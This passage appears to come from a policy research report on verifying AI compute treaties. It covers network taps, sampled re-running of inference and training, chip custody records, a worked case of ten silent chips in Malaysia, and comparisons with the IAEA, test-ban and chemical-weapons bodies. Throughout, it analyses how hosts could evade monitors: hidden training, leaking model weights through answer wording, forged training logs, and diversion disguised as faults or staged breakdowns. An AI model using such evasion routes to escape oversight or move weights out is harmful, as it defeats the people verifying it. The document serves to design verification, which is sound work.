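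5. **Disclosure.** If the machines agree, they release a result in a form that the parties settled in advance. For a clean record, it might contain only the hashes that the monitor had challenged. For a violation, it might point to the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

A host that can't produce traffic matching a challenged hash fails the check, so deleting embarrassing records would not help. A re-run that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, and the parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating it. Because the monitor examines traffic after it is captured, it can also apply tests developed since the capture.

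The host cannot omit a message from this record, because the tap hashes whatever passes. But the host could still run a secret job that sends nothing out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the tap in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and acknowledge that it blocks the removal of results but does not directly prevent hidden computation. A host could use a secretly trained model inside the building, but it would struggle to get a copy out.

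Even that depends on the taps covering every route. Cankaya and colleagues leave out radio signals, power lines and other side routes, which guards and sensors would have to watch. They also calculate how much data a host could hide in the wording of a model's answers. If re-running leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word), 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it makes the accuracy of re-running a central problem for the design.

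Nobody has built the full device. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Engineers have built simpler devices that clean up traffic at that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Training is harder to monitor than answering customers' queries, because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. The device would have to treat an entire training cluster as one sealed unit or tap much faster internal cables.

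Readers of the draft objected that the scheme covers only declared data centres. Naci Cankaya, who wrote the draft, agreed that the parties would also need to track chips, but treats that as a separate problem.

### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as many chips as the host owns, so the monitor has to sample. If a share *f* of the records is false and the monitor checks *n* at random, then:

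chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true record. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records, whether a hundred thousand or a billion, makes almost no difference.

The formula holds only if the host committed to its records before anyone chose the sample and could not predict the choice. To make the choice unpredictable, the host and the monitor can each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and combine them to select the records. Sampling can also catch only false records that are in the pool, so checking 300 log entries gives the monitor no information about a job that nobody logged.

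The chance of detection also depends on how reliably each check exposes a false record. If a check of a false record exposes it only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Small violations are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the monitor needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. If there is a single forbidden request among a billion, 3,000 checks have only about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works better for enforcing a rule about large training runs, which would fill many records, than for enforcing a ban on asking a model one dangerous question.

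A monitor can deter violations without being nearly certain of detecting each one. The draft borrows the idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such an adversary is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. It also has to evade detection every time. If each day's checks had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden training run, independently of other days, a thirty-day run would have about a 4% chance of finishing undetected.

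A ten-day run would have a 35% chance, which some governments might accept if they thought the resulting model would be decisive. The calculation also depends on a real penalty for getting caught, and Iklé doubted that other states would impose one.

One commenter on the draft objected that if honest hosts often fail checks by accident, a cheat can hide among the false alarms as the monitor gets used to ignoring them. If 1% of honest records fail, then by the same formula, 300 checks of an entirely honest host would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

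### Re-running the work

An honest record can fail to match when the computation is rerun, because computers round numbers. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once, and the order can change the result. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would round 100.8 to 101. In a language model, such a small difference can occasionally change the next word, and then everything after it.

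*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although its settings should have removed any randomness. In the paper's method, the checker avoids much of this problem by feeding the prompt and the host's whole answer into its own copy of the model in a single pass, instead of generating a new answer. Using the same random seed, the checker then tests at each position whether its copy would have chosen the same next token.

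More than 98% of tokens matched. The remaining differences were regular enough that, from 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify hosts that had secretly substituted a cheaper, heavily compressed version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%. When they accepted several types of GPU as honest, they could not reliably detect a slight change in one model's randomness setting. A treaty that allowed many kinds of hardware would likewise make cheating harder to detect.

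The alternative is to reproduce the rounding itself. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a checker can do this if the host logs the chip model, the exact AI model, how the host divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. The first four rarely change, and the batch size is one whole number for each pass through the model.

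Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors. In one test, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model with no wrong bits. With exact matching, a monitor can treat any difference as a fault or a false record rather than harmless rounding. Cankaya also estimates that 3,200 checks a day on a much larger model would need about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the extra computation of imitating a GPU is included.

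The method fails when GPU threads add to the same total in an order that varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in some compressed models. In *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), all 44 test cases gave identical results on repeated runs, but the tests used a single machine, and the paper warns against assuming the same of other hardware. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU differed from the original. A treaty body would have to measure the failure rate on the host's own equipment before it could interpret a mismatch.

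Where some variation is unavoidable, the parties could agree on how much to allow. *TAO* (2025) describes a system that sets a tolerance for each type of operation and, when two parties disagree, uses committed records to trace the dispute to a single operation. A check that needs little compute can then settle it. The tolerances must be set carefully, because a cheat can exploit any variation they allow.

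These experiments mostly concern inference, or running a finished model. Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on the one before and the software uses more operations whose results can depend on which thread finishes first. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) repeated only short stretches of training. The trainer saved the model's state at regular points and committed to each batch of saved states with a Merkle root. The checker then picked stretches at random, reran each from its saved state and compared the end points.

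In 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small model, Nguyen and colleagues' full system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the kind of model. At the highest rate, an honest developer submitting 100 runs might have to explain four of them. The experiment also showed why a monitor should repeat some of the computation: re-running could expose a fake run that copied the learning statistics of a real one, but checking the statistics could not. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, however, and the largest commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. Nguyen and colleagues also note that other researchers have forged logs that pass an earlier re-running scheme, using less computation than honest training.

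Cryptographic proofs may eventually let a monitor check a computation without repeating it or seeing the model. *Seal, Then Sample* committed to 163 pieces of one run of a 70-billion-parameter model and then proved five of them. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing the run and its proof took nearly 14 hours. With so few pieces proved, a host that falsified one piece would have only a 3% chance of being caught.

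### Custody records for the chip

Data centres' records can account for all the work only if every chip that could do it is in a data centre that keeps records. Custody records address this problem by following each chip from the factory to its declared site. They can be checked against the number of chips made, an outside total that is much easier to count than chip-hours.

For American exports, much of the paperwork already exists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest drawing a random sample of chips and tracing each one through the licence, invoice, export filing, bill of lading, warehouse receipt and inventory log. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Chips may also pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to one of a few large distributors, and then to any of many small resellers.

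The audit trail is weakest after chips reach the customer. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer in total, but not how many the customer still has. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them, and they report twice a year.

A treaty would need a stricter system. Both sides of each handover should sign the same entry, which lists the chips' serial numbers, and lodge its hash that day. If only the seller signed, it could record a delivery that never happened. A seller and buyer working together could still sign a false entry, so the treaty parties should also send a witness to the points where chips enter and leave the system.

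| Handover | Who should sign | What the entry should show |
|---|---|---|
| Factory to chip designer or server builder | Both companies, and a treaty witness | How many chips left the production line, with their serial numbers and public keys |
| Seller to carrier | Both companies | Which chips are in which crate, and where it is going |
| Carrier to distributor or reseller | Both companies | The chips that arrived, and any missing or damaged |
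| Reseller to data centre | Both companies, and a treaty inspector | A fresh signed reply from each chip once it is running |
| Data centre to repairer or recycler | Both companies, and a treaty witness for scrapping | The chip's return, or its destruction |

The signed reply on arrival would help to guard against dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case.

Sampling works well on chips because diversion usually removes a noticeable share of them. If 300 of a company's 2,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have a 96% chance of finding that at least one was gone. Full custody records would also show who last signed for it. In the earlier example, where 25,000 of a million chips were unaccounted for, the monitor would have the last signer for each missing chip to question, rather than only a total.

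Chips already sold have no such trail. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing a baseline, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then monitoring the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argues in its *Summary* of their work (2026) that inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately with current technology.

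Inspectors could count only the chips a host showed them. If smugglers moved 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as Tavenner's estimate suggests, and China declared none of them, custody records that began in 2027 would never include them. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 45 training runs of 10²⁵ operations every month.

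## From one alert to a supported conclusion: a worked case

A custody record shows who last signed for a chip. If the chip later stops reporting, a monitor still has to find out whether it broke, somebody sold it or a government took it.

This case is invented. A company near Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, runs a data centre with 2,000 AI chips. The site is one of fifty that size, and a monitor uses ping-based location verification to check all 100,000 chips. In March, ten chips at the Malaysian site stop responding to these checks. The monitor tries them every day, but they still haven't responded by the end of the month. The other 1,990 respond as usual, and the company says it does not know what is wrong.

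### What one alert is worth

Suppose that in any month 0.1% of honestly kept chips fail every attempt to confirm their location. The earlier figure of 2% was higher because it counted chips that failed to answer for any reason, and most of those would answer at least once in a month of daily attempts. Suppose also that smugglers divert 10 of the 100,000 chips and that the check detects 90% of diversions. The monitor would then get about 109 alerts, of which about 100 would come from honestly kept chips and 9, or about 8%, from diverted ones.

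An alert is a very useful lead because it raises the chance that a chip is diverted from 1 in 10,000, the rate for a chip picked at random, to about 1 in 12. Inspectors who followed up all 109 alerts would find nine diverted chips, while checking 109 chips at random would give them about a 1% chance of finding even one. But if the monitor publicly accused the owner of every silent chip, it would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

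The 0.1% is an assumption, but hardware faults would account for part of it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 chips would need about 38 replacements a month, which leaves 62 for bad cables, new firewalls and failed software updates. The study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

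Nobody knows the rate of diversion well either. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 19,000 a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. On those figures, smugglers would be taking very roughly one chip in a thousand each month. At that rate the pool would lose 100 chips a month instead of 10, and an alert would be right 47% of the time. That percentage is too high if, as is likely, smugglers took many of those chips before anybody switched them on. An American official who thinks smuggling is common and a Malaysian official who thinks it is rare could therefore defend very different readings of the same list.

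Ten silent chips in one building look more suspicious than ten scattered around the world, but a single failed network switch could silence a whole rack. If chips failed independently, the Malaysian site would have about two silent chips in a typical month, and ten or more would turn up by chance somewhere among the fifty sites about once in 36 years. The monitor can therefore rule out ten unrelated breakdowns. However, ten alerts with a single cause provide about as much evidence as one alert. Since nobody has published figures on how often whole racks go silent, the monitor in this case starts from the 8%.

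### Adding a second source

The monitor could next make the random return request that Avellar and Grunewald propose, naming the ten serial numbers and giving the company 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A broken chip can't sign anything, but the company can still ship it, so the request would distinguish broken chips from missing ones.

Suppose a company that has sold its chips always fails to produce them when asked, and an honest company fails 2% of the time, perhaps because the chips have gone back to the maker for repair. Failure is then 50 times as likely if the company has sold the chips. All 9 true alerts remain after this test, along with 2 of the 100 false ones, so 9 of the 11 alerts left, or 82%, are true.

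Now suppose Malaysian customs officers find that in the week the chips went silent, the company sent Hong Kong a crate of "computer parts" of about the right weight. If smugglers always leave such a record and 2% of honest companies have one by coincidence, the record is also 50 times more likely if the company diverted the chips. On average, only 0.04 of the 2 false alerts would be matched by such a record, so the monitor can be 99.6% sure that the company diverted the chips.

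The general rule uses odds, the number of true cases for each false one:

odds after the check = odds before the check × how many times likelier the result is if diversion happened

The odds start at 9 to 100, rise to 450 to 100 after the return request, and reach 22,500 to 100 after the customs record.

Smugglers do not always leave records. If half of them did, and only 1% of honest companies had a similar record by coincidence, smugglers would still be 50 times as likely as honest companies to have one. The monitor could be just as sure about the companies it caught, but it would miss half the smugglers.

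For comparison, Epoch AI's model assumes that public allegations of chip smuggling are accurate about 80% of the time, with a range of 61% to 94%, and gives indictments more weight than press reports. By that measure, an alert and one good check would make the monitor about as confident of the diversion as a press report would.

### Checks that repeat the same mistake

The multiplication works only if the two checks would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the monitor followed the return request with an inspection instead of a customs search, and both used the same list of serial numbers. If a clerk had typed ten wrong numbers into the list, the company would fail the return request because it never had those chips, and the inspector would not find them either.

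If wrong lists caused one of the two false alerts that survived the return request, the inspection would repeat that mistake. About 1.02 false alerts would survive on average instead of 0.04, and the monitor could be only 90% sure. If wrong lists caused both, the monitor would still be only 82% sure after the inspection. An inspector could avoid repeating the mistake by counting every chip in the building and comparing the count with the manufacturer's shipping records.

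Separate checks can also depend on the same key. If two landmark servers both receive fast replies, their delay measurements support each other because each server has its own clock, but someone with a copied key would fool both.

The timing check and the identity check may also both depend on Nvidia. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia's own servers time the chips' replies, and Nvidia provides the service behind Fleet Intelligence's identity check. If ten chips dropped out of both checks on the same day, a single faulty update from Nvidia could explain it.

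Baker and colleagues call their six ways of checking an AI treaty "largely independent". That seems right for chip security features and whistleblowers, because the two would not fail in the same way. It seems overstated for network taps and power sensors, because the monitor would probably analyse the data from both on specially secured groups of computers, and anyone who compromised those computers could defeat both checks.

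Epoch AI's smuggling figures have a similar problem. It made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, about 530,000 H100-equivalents (chips counted by how many H100s would match their speed), and another from evidence of sales inside China, about 700,000. The two figures are fairly close, but the evidence behind them overlaps. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that Financial Times reporters found on sale in China were also in the Super Micro indictment. Averaging the two estimates narrowed the range of uncertainty, but some of that narrowing is unjustified because the estimates share evidence.

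### Which checks could confirm the alert

| Check | Who controls it | What it could add about the ten chips | Mistake it could share with the chips' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and serial-number count | The inspectors, although the host controls the building | Whether the slots are empty | A wrong list of chips; a copied key, if the inspectors rely on signed replies |
| Satellite and power data | Satellite companies and governments; the host or its utility, for meters | Almost nothing | None |
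| Trade records | Customs services, using forms that traders fill in | Whether a suspicious crate left the country | A wrong entry, if the list of chips came from the same invoices |
| Neutral re-measurement | A body that belongs to neither side | Whether the chips answer somebody else's server | A copied key, faulty software from the maker or a broken connection at the site |
| Informants | The informant, and whoever pays or protects them | Who took the chips, and on whose orders | None, unless the informant heard about the alert and is repeating it |

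Counting chips can reveal a large gap without explaining it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's staff found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 might be in China, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for none having been diverted. Kondi found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate further.

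Satellite evidence doesn't depend on the chips' output, but it is far too coarse for this case. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. Ten chips would use about as much power as four electric kettles. Even the whole Malaysian site, at about 2 megawatts, is below the threshold.

Satellite estimates of bigger sites are also rough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that 80% of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site could plausibly have from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei could add or remove 20,000 without contradicting the estimate. Satellite data would help more in a treaty dispute over an entire hidden site, though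 Scher and Thiergart doubt that imagery can distinguish AI data centres from others.

Trade records can reveal much smaller quantities. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment. That is the price of about nine H100s at $30,000 each, so a shipment of ten chips would be close to the average.

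Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. But this evidence is unusually useful in a dispute with China because the larger figure is China's own, so Beijing would find it difficult to call it an American forgery. China could, however, stop publishing the data.

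A neutral body could ping the chips from its own servers, which would reveal any fault in the first monitor's servers. If the chips are disconnected, it will also get no response. If a chip does respond, a hardware fingerprint of the kind Tee and Happel tested would identify it without relying on its key.

Informants can reveal who took the chips and why, which machines can't. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but write that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Taking ten chips might require only two accomplices, while running a secret data centre would require hundreds.

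### Through export enforcement

In the invented case, the company misses the 48-hour deadline and tells BIS that it sent the ten chips to a repair firm in Singapore. The repair firm has no record of them. An American official visits with Malaysia's permission and finds ten empty slots.

At this point, BIS can refuse the company's next licence or restrict its purchases without establishing where the chips are, who has them or whether any Malaysian official knew. A prosecution would also need proof of intent. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on evidence of this kind.

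BIS might also stop much earlier. Ten H100s are worth about $300,000, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. If ten burnt-out chips had arrived at the embassy the next day, the case would have closed then. Even if BIS never followed up, its record of ten silent chips would matter if the company lost another ten in June.

### The same alert under a treaty

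In a second version of the case, the data centre is in China and a treaty body takes BIS's place. The treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and China has declared the 2,000 chips. Ten H100s could do about 10²² operations a month, so they would need more than eighty years to complete a run that exceeds the limit. The loss itself is harmless, but the treaty body still has to investigate because it might be a sign of a larger violation.

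A state accusing China of violating the treaty has to establish more than BIS did. It must show that the chips have left the site, that they are not scrap, and that the treaty makes China responsible for them. It must also convince third states, which will give less weight to the same checks if the accuser runs them.

Suppose American officials ran the return request and reported that the chips never arrived, and Brazil thought there was a 10% chance that they would report this even if it were false. About 12 of the 100 false alerts would then survive the request instead of 2, and Brazil would be only 43% sure that China had diverted the chips. If the same officials then produced the customs record, Brazil's confidence would rise to just 47%, because officials who lied about the return request would presumably lie about the crate as well. If a neutral body that Brazil trusted found the record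 instead, Brazil would be 97% sure.

Checks run by the same accuser can therefore share an error, as can checks that rely on the same key or vendor. A government that hopes to persuade other states should arrange before any dispute for someone else to run at least one check, because China is unlikely to admit new inspectors after an accusation.

The treaty body also doesn't have to accuse China. If China produced the ten dead chips, the case would be over. If China found that a warehouse manager had sold them and prosecuted the manager, most governments would probably be satisfied. If nobody could find the chips or explain their absence, the body could report that without claiming that China had taken them.

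### Fault, smuggler or government policy

A landmark server can't show why a chip is missing, so investigators need other evidence to tell the explanations apart. A fault usually leaves a dead chip and a repair request that predates the alert. Smugglers leave payment records and false documents, and they usually have to deceive their own government too. If a government ordered the diversion, it would have little reason to look for the chips, and investigators might find the same excuse at several sites or trace the chips to a state laboratory.

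A host could also disguise violations as faults. In the 100,000-chip pool, the monitor expects about 100 genuine failures a month, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about 10. Nine diverted chips a month would not stand out from that variation. Over a year, the monitor would expect 1,200 failures, give or take 35, and the 108 extra would stand out. The annual comparison works only if the monitor knows the genuine failure rate very accurately. If the true monthly rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, genuine faults would produce 1,320 failures a year, and the monitor could easily mistake the 120 extra for diversion or dismiss real diversion as ordinary faults.

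A host that takes ten chips a month would gain only 600 in five years, while one that takes 100 a month would double the failure rate and attract attention almost at once. A staged breakdown would be more dangerous. A host could claim that a bad software update had stopped 5,000 chips from responding, bring 4,000 back over the following weeks and write off the other 1,000 as damaged.

The best protection is to make the host hand over each failed chip to a neutral laboratory, which would confirm its identity and destroy it in front of witnesses. Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats can move a serial number from one chip to another or submit a replica, so the laboratory would have to check carefully. Otherwise, a broken GPU with the right label could be passed off as one that is still working in a hidden data centre.

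### A sequence agreed in advance

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves open how the parties should escalate an investigation. A plausible procedure has five steps.

1. Query. The treaty body privately gives the host the ten serial numbers and asks for an explanation within, say, three days. The host's written answer goes on record, so it can't change its story later.
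2. Repair time. The host fixes the connection or hands over the dead chips. The time allowed should depend on how many chips are silent.
3. Re-test. Servers run by several parties send fresh challenges to the ten chips and to a random sample of the others. A chip that answers now may still have been elsewhere last week, so the host must also account for the gap.
4. Inspection. If any chips are still silent or missing, inspectors visit without warning, count every chip, and ask a sample to sign a random number.
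5. Finding. The authorised body concludes that there was a fault, that the host broke a rule, or that it could not verify compliance.

The repair time needs a limit because 10,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵-operation run in thirty days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the parties were willing to risk a tenth of that, they could allow 30,000 chip-days of silence. A host with 10,000 silent chips would have three days to repair them, and one with 1,000 would have thirty. By this rule, ten chips could stay silent for about eight years, so the treaty would also need a fixed maximum, perhaps thirty days.

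A cheat could use the repair time to return the ten chips, and there would be a record of how long they were gone. That might be a better result than an accusation for a small diversion, but it would be a bad one for 10,000 chips, since the host might keep a model it had trained in the meantime.

Inspections also have to come as a surprise. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Inspections have to cover undeclared sites too. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because it focused on checking the facilities Iraq had declared.

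The draft calls for a procedure that ends by attributing every anomaly to either technical error or malice, which is probably too much to ask. A fire can destroy a rack and the evidence of what was in it, and investigators forced to choose between two answers will sometimes choose the wrong one. A third finding, that the body could not verify compliance, is more honest, and the IAEA's Board used it for North Korea. But a cheat would much prefer it to a finding of violation, so the treaty would have to attach some consequence to it, such as more frequent inspections or a requirement to switch off an equivalent number of chips.

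### When refusing an inspection is evidence

How much a government's refusal to allow an inspection proves depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose that chips are missing from a declared site in 100 cases, and that smugglers acted alone in 90 of them and the government ordered the diversion in 10. Suppose also that guilty governments refuse an inspection 60% of the time, and that innocent ones refuse 10% of the time because they have military secrets or resent the accusation. Then 6 guilty governments and 9 innocent ones would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the chance that the government is responsible from 10% to 40%, which is a strong reason to keep investigating but not enough for an accusation.

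If innocent governments refused only 1% of the time, there would be 6 refusals from guilty governments and 0.9 from innocent ones, so 87% of refusals would come from guilty governments. If innocent governments refused as often as guilty ones, a refusal would not be evidence of guilt.

Treaty negotiators can therefore make a refused inspection more informative by removing innocent reasons to refuse. They could let the host cover its other equipment and limit the first visit to counting chips. Routine visits when no violation is suspected would also help, because a government that regularly admits inspectors would struggle to explain a sudden refusal.

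The inspectors' request also has to be reasonable. Many innocent governments will refuse to let inspectors search an entire military base over ten missing chips, but few will refuse to show them ten slots in one rack. A host with a real secret to protect could offer an alternative, such as bringing the chips to the gate for a neutral inspector to test. A host that refused both the visit and any such test would have a much harder time convincing Brazil or India that it was only protecting a secret.

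## Who examines the evidence, who decides, and how secrets are kept

In the worked case of the ten missing chips, a treaty body questioned the host, sent inspectors and decided on the finding. No such body exists for AI. The closest models are the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the organisation that runs the monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty. They differ in who sees the evidence, who rules on it and how the accused can answer.

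### A board that votes

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the agreements that Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons each sign with the IAEA. Paragraph 19 lets the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, report a state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly if it finds the IAEA "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board can do this even if inspectors have not found a bomb or shown where the material went.

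In *Defining Noncompliance*, written while he ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office, Carlson explains that IAEA inspectors decide whether the facts look like non-compliance, the director general must pass their report to the Board, and the Board decides whether the breach is serious enough. He thinks governments should judge on the balance of probabilities, because inspectors will rarely catch a state with a weapon, and a Board that insisted on proof might get it too late. Once the IAEA has shown that a state failed to declare something significant, and the purpose is not clearly peaceful, the state must provide reassurance.

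That standard is much lower than the ICJ's "fully conclusive" evidence, but the Board is also making a smaller claim. An AI treaty could use almost the same wording for a finding that the treaty's own body could not verify compliance.

The accused state gets several chances to reply. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the IAEA has several steps for seeking clarification from a state and reporting concerns to the Board. The state can join the Board's discussion, and the Board must give it "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. But the state can't appeal a finding under paragraph 19. The template agreement lets most disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides, but it excludes these findings.

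A small state with no laboratory, such as Uruguay, gets the IAEA inspectors' conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. The IAEA may give specific information about a state only to its Board and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries only if the Board and the states concerned agree. When Uruguay has no seat on the Board, it mostly has to trust the states that do.

Board members are also governments with allies. Carlson counts five states that the Board had found in non-compliance by 2009, without an agreed definition of the term. He thinks Iran's non-compliance was clear in 2003, but the Board waited three years while governments tried to negotiate. It never made such a finding against South Korea or Egypt, which had also done undeclared nuclear work. Carlson thinks this was because neither seemed to intend to produce material on a larger scale. Goldschmidt, a former head of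 safeguards at the IAEA, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) why the Board had not reported them to the Security Council.

In June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and also cited the agency's inability to verify that there had been no diversion. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three against.

### Data for everyone and no verdict

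The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not, but its monitoring network operates anyway. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for 321 stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. The states that host the stations own and run them, under the authority of a secretariat in Vienna.

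Every member gets all the data, raw and processed. The secretariat's data centre lists the events it detects and screens out those that look natural, but member states make the "final judgements" about what happened. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the organisation's head announced an "unusual seismic event" and left it to governments to call it a nuclear test.

This gives Uruguay much more to work with than the IAEA's rules do. It can ask the centre's experts to analyse an event, free of charge if the analysis takes a reasonable amount of work. It can also supply its own software, which the centre will install and run on the data. The result counts as Uruguay's own analysis, though every member can see it. Uruguay would still need at least one person who could tell a good analysis from a bad one.

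A chip treaty could do the same with its landmark servers, and let every member download the signed replies and the delays.

Once the test-ban treaty was in force, any member could ask for an inspection. The request may use data from the network, or technical information that the state's own satellites and sensors collected in line with international law. This seems to rule out a request that relies on a defector's story. The requesting state must also supply "all data upon which the request is based", so it can't base a request on evidence it refuses to show.

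The accused has more detailed rights here than under the IAEA's template:

- It hears of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to answer the secretariat's questions, before the Executive Council votes.
- No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may propose an observer. The accused can refuse, but the inspectors' report must record the refusal.
- Its officials may accompany the inspectors, receive copies of their photographs and measurements, and ask them to document further facts.
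- It sees the draft report and has 48 hours to comment. The director general must attach the comments to the version that goes to every member.

The Council can also punish a state for an abusive request by charging it for the preparations or suspending its right to ask for inspections. An AI treaty might need a similar rule to discourage false alarms that would force a rival to open its data centres.

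### Two laboratories for every sample

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the United States, China and Russia are all members. Its rules on samples would have prevented much of the confusion over yellow rain.

The inspected state's staff normally take samples while OPCW inspectors watch. The state may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate. The inspectors analyse samples on the spot if they can. If they send any away, the OPCW's secretariat must track them, and at least two laboratories that it has designated must analyse them. Laboratories earn and keep that status by identifying chemicals in test samples whose contents the OPCW does not reveal.

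Uruguay can compare two results without having to own the laboratories that produced them. If the accused thinks the laboratories are wrong, it can analyse its own portion and publish a rival measurement rather than only object.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and Britain accused Russia. The British government's laboratory at Porton Down had already identified the nerve agent when Britain invited the OPCW, whose team collected its own samples and took portions of Britain's. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed what the chemical was but did not identify who had made it. Russia still denied responsibility, but other countries no longer had to take Britain's word for the chemistry. Many of Britain's allies evidently did not need those results, since more than twenty governments had expelled Russian diplomats about two weeks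 earlier.

Inspectors can't divide a chip between laboratories and keep it working. They could send two chips from the same rack to different laboratories and leave a third with the host, although a hidden fault might be in only one of them. Digital records are easier to share than blood or soil samples because every copy is identical.

The chemical and test-ban treaties have nearly opposite voting rules for inspections. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes from a Council of 51. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of a Council of 41 vote within twelve hours to stop it. If half of each Council supported an inspection, a quarter opposed it and a quarter abstained, only the chemical inspection would go ahead. The difference matters because many governments prefer to abstain, as 78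 did when the General Assembly voted on the INF Treaty in 2018.

| | IAEA | Test-ban organisation | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules on the evidence | A Board of 35 states | Each member for itself; a Council reviews inspection reports | A Council of 41 states and the full membership |
| What a state with no laboratory gets | A conclusion, with little of the evidence | All the data and free expert analysis | Results from at least two laboratories |
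| How the accused can reply | By joining the Board's discussion and offering reassurance | By explaining before the vote and adding comments to the report | By analysing its own share of each sample |
| Main weakness as persuasion | Votes may follow alliances | A state can avoid reaching a conclusion | Chemistry rarely shows who was responsible |

### The accuser's secrets

All these procedures assume that somebody can show the evidence. If the United States published a message it had intercepted between two Chinese engineers, China would learn which line the Americans were tapping. If only a dozen people knew about a hidden data centre, a detailed accusation might lead the police to the informant.

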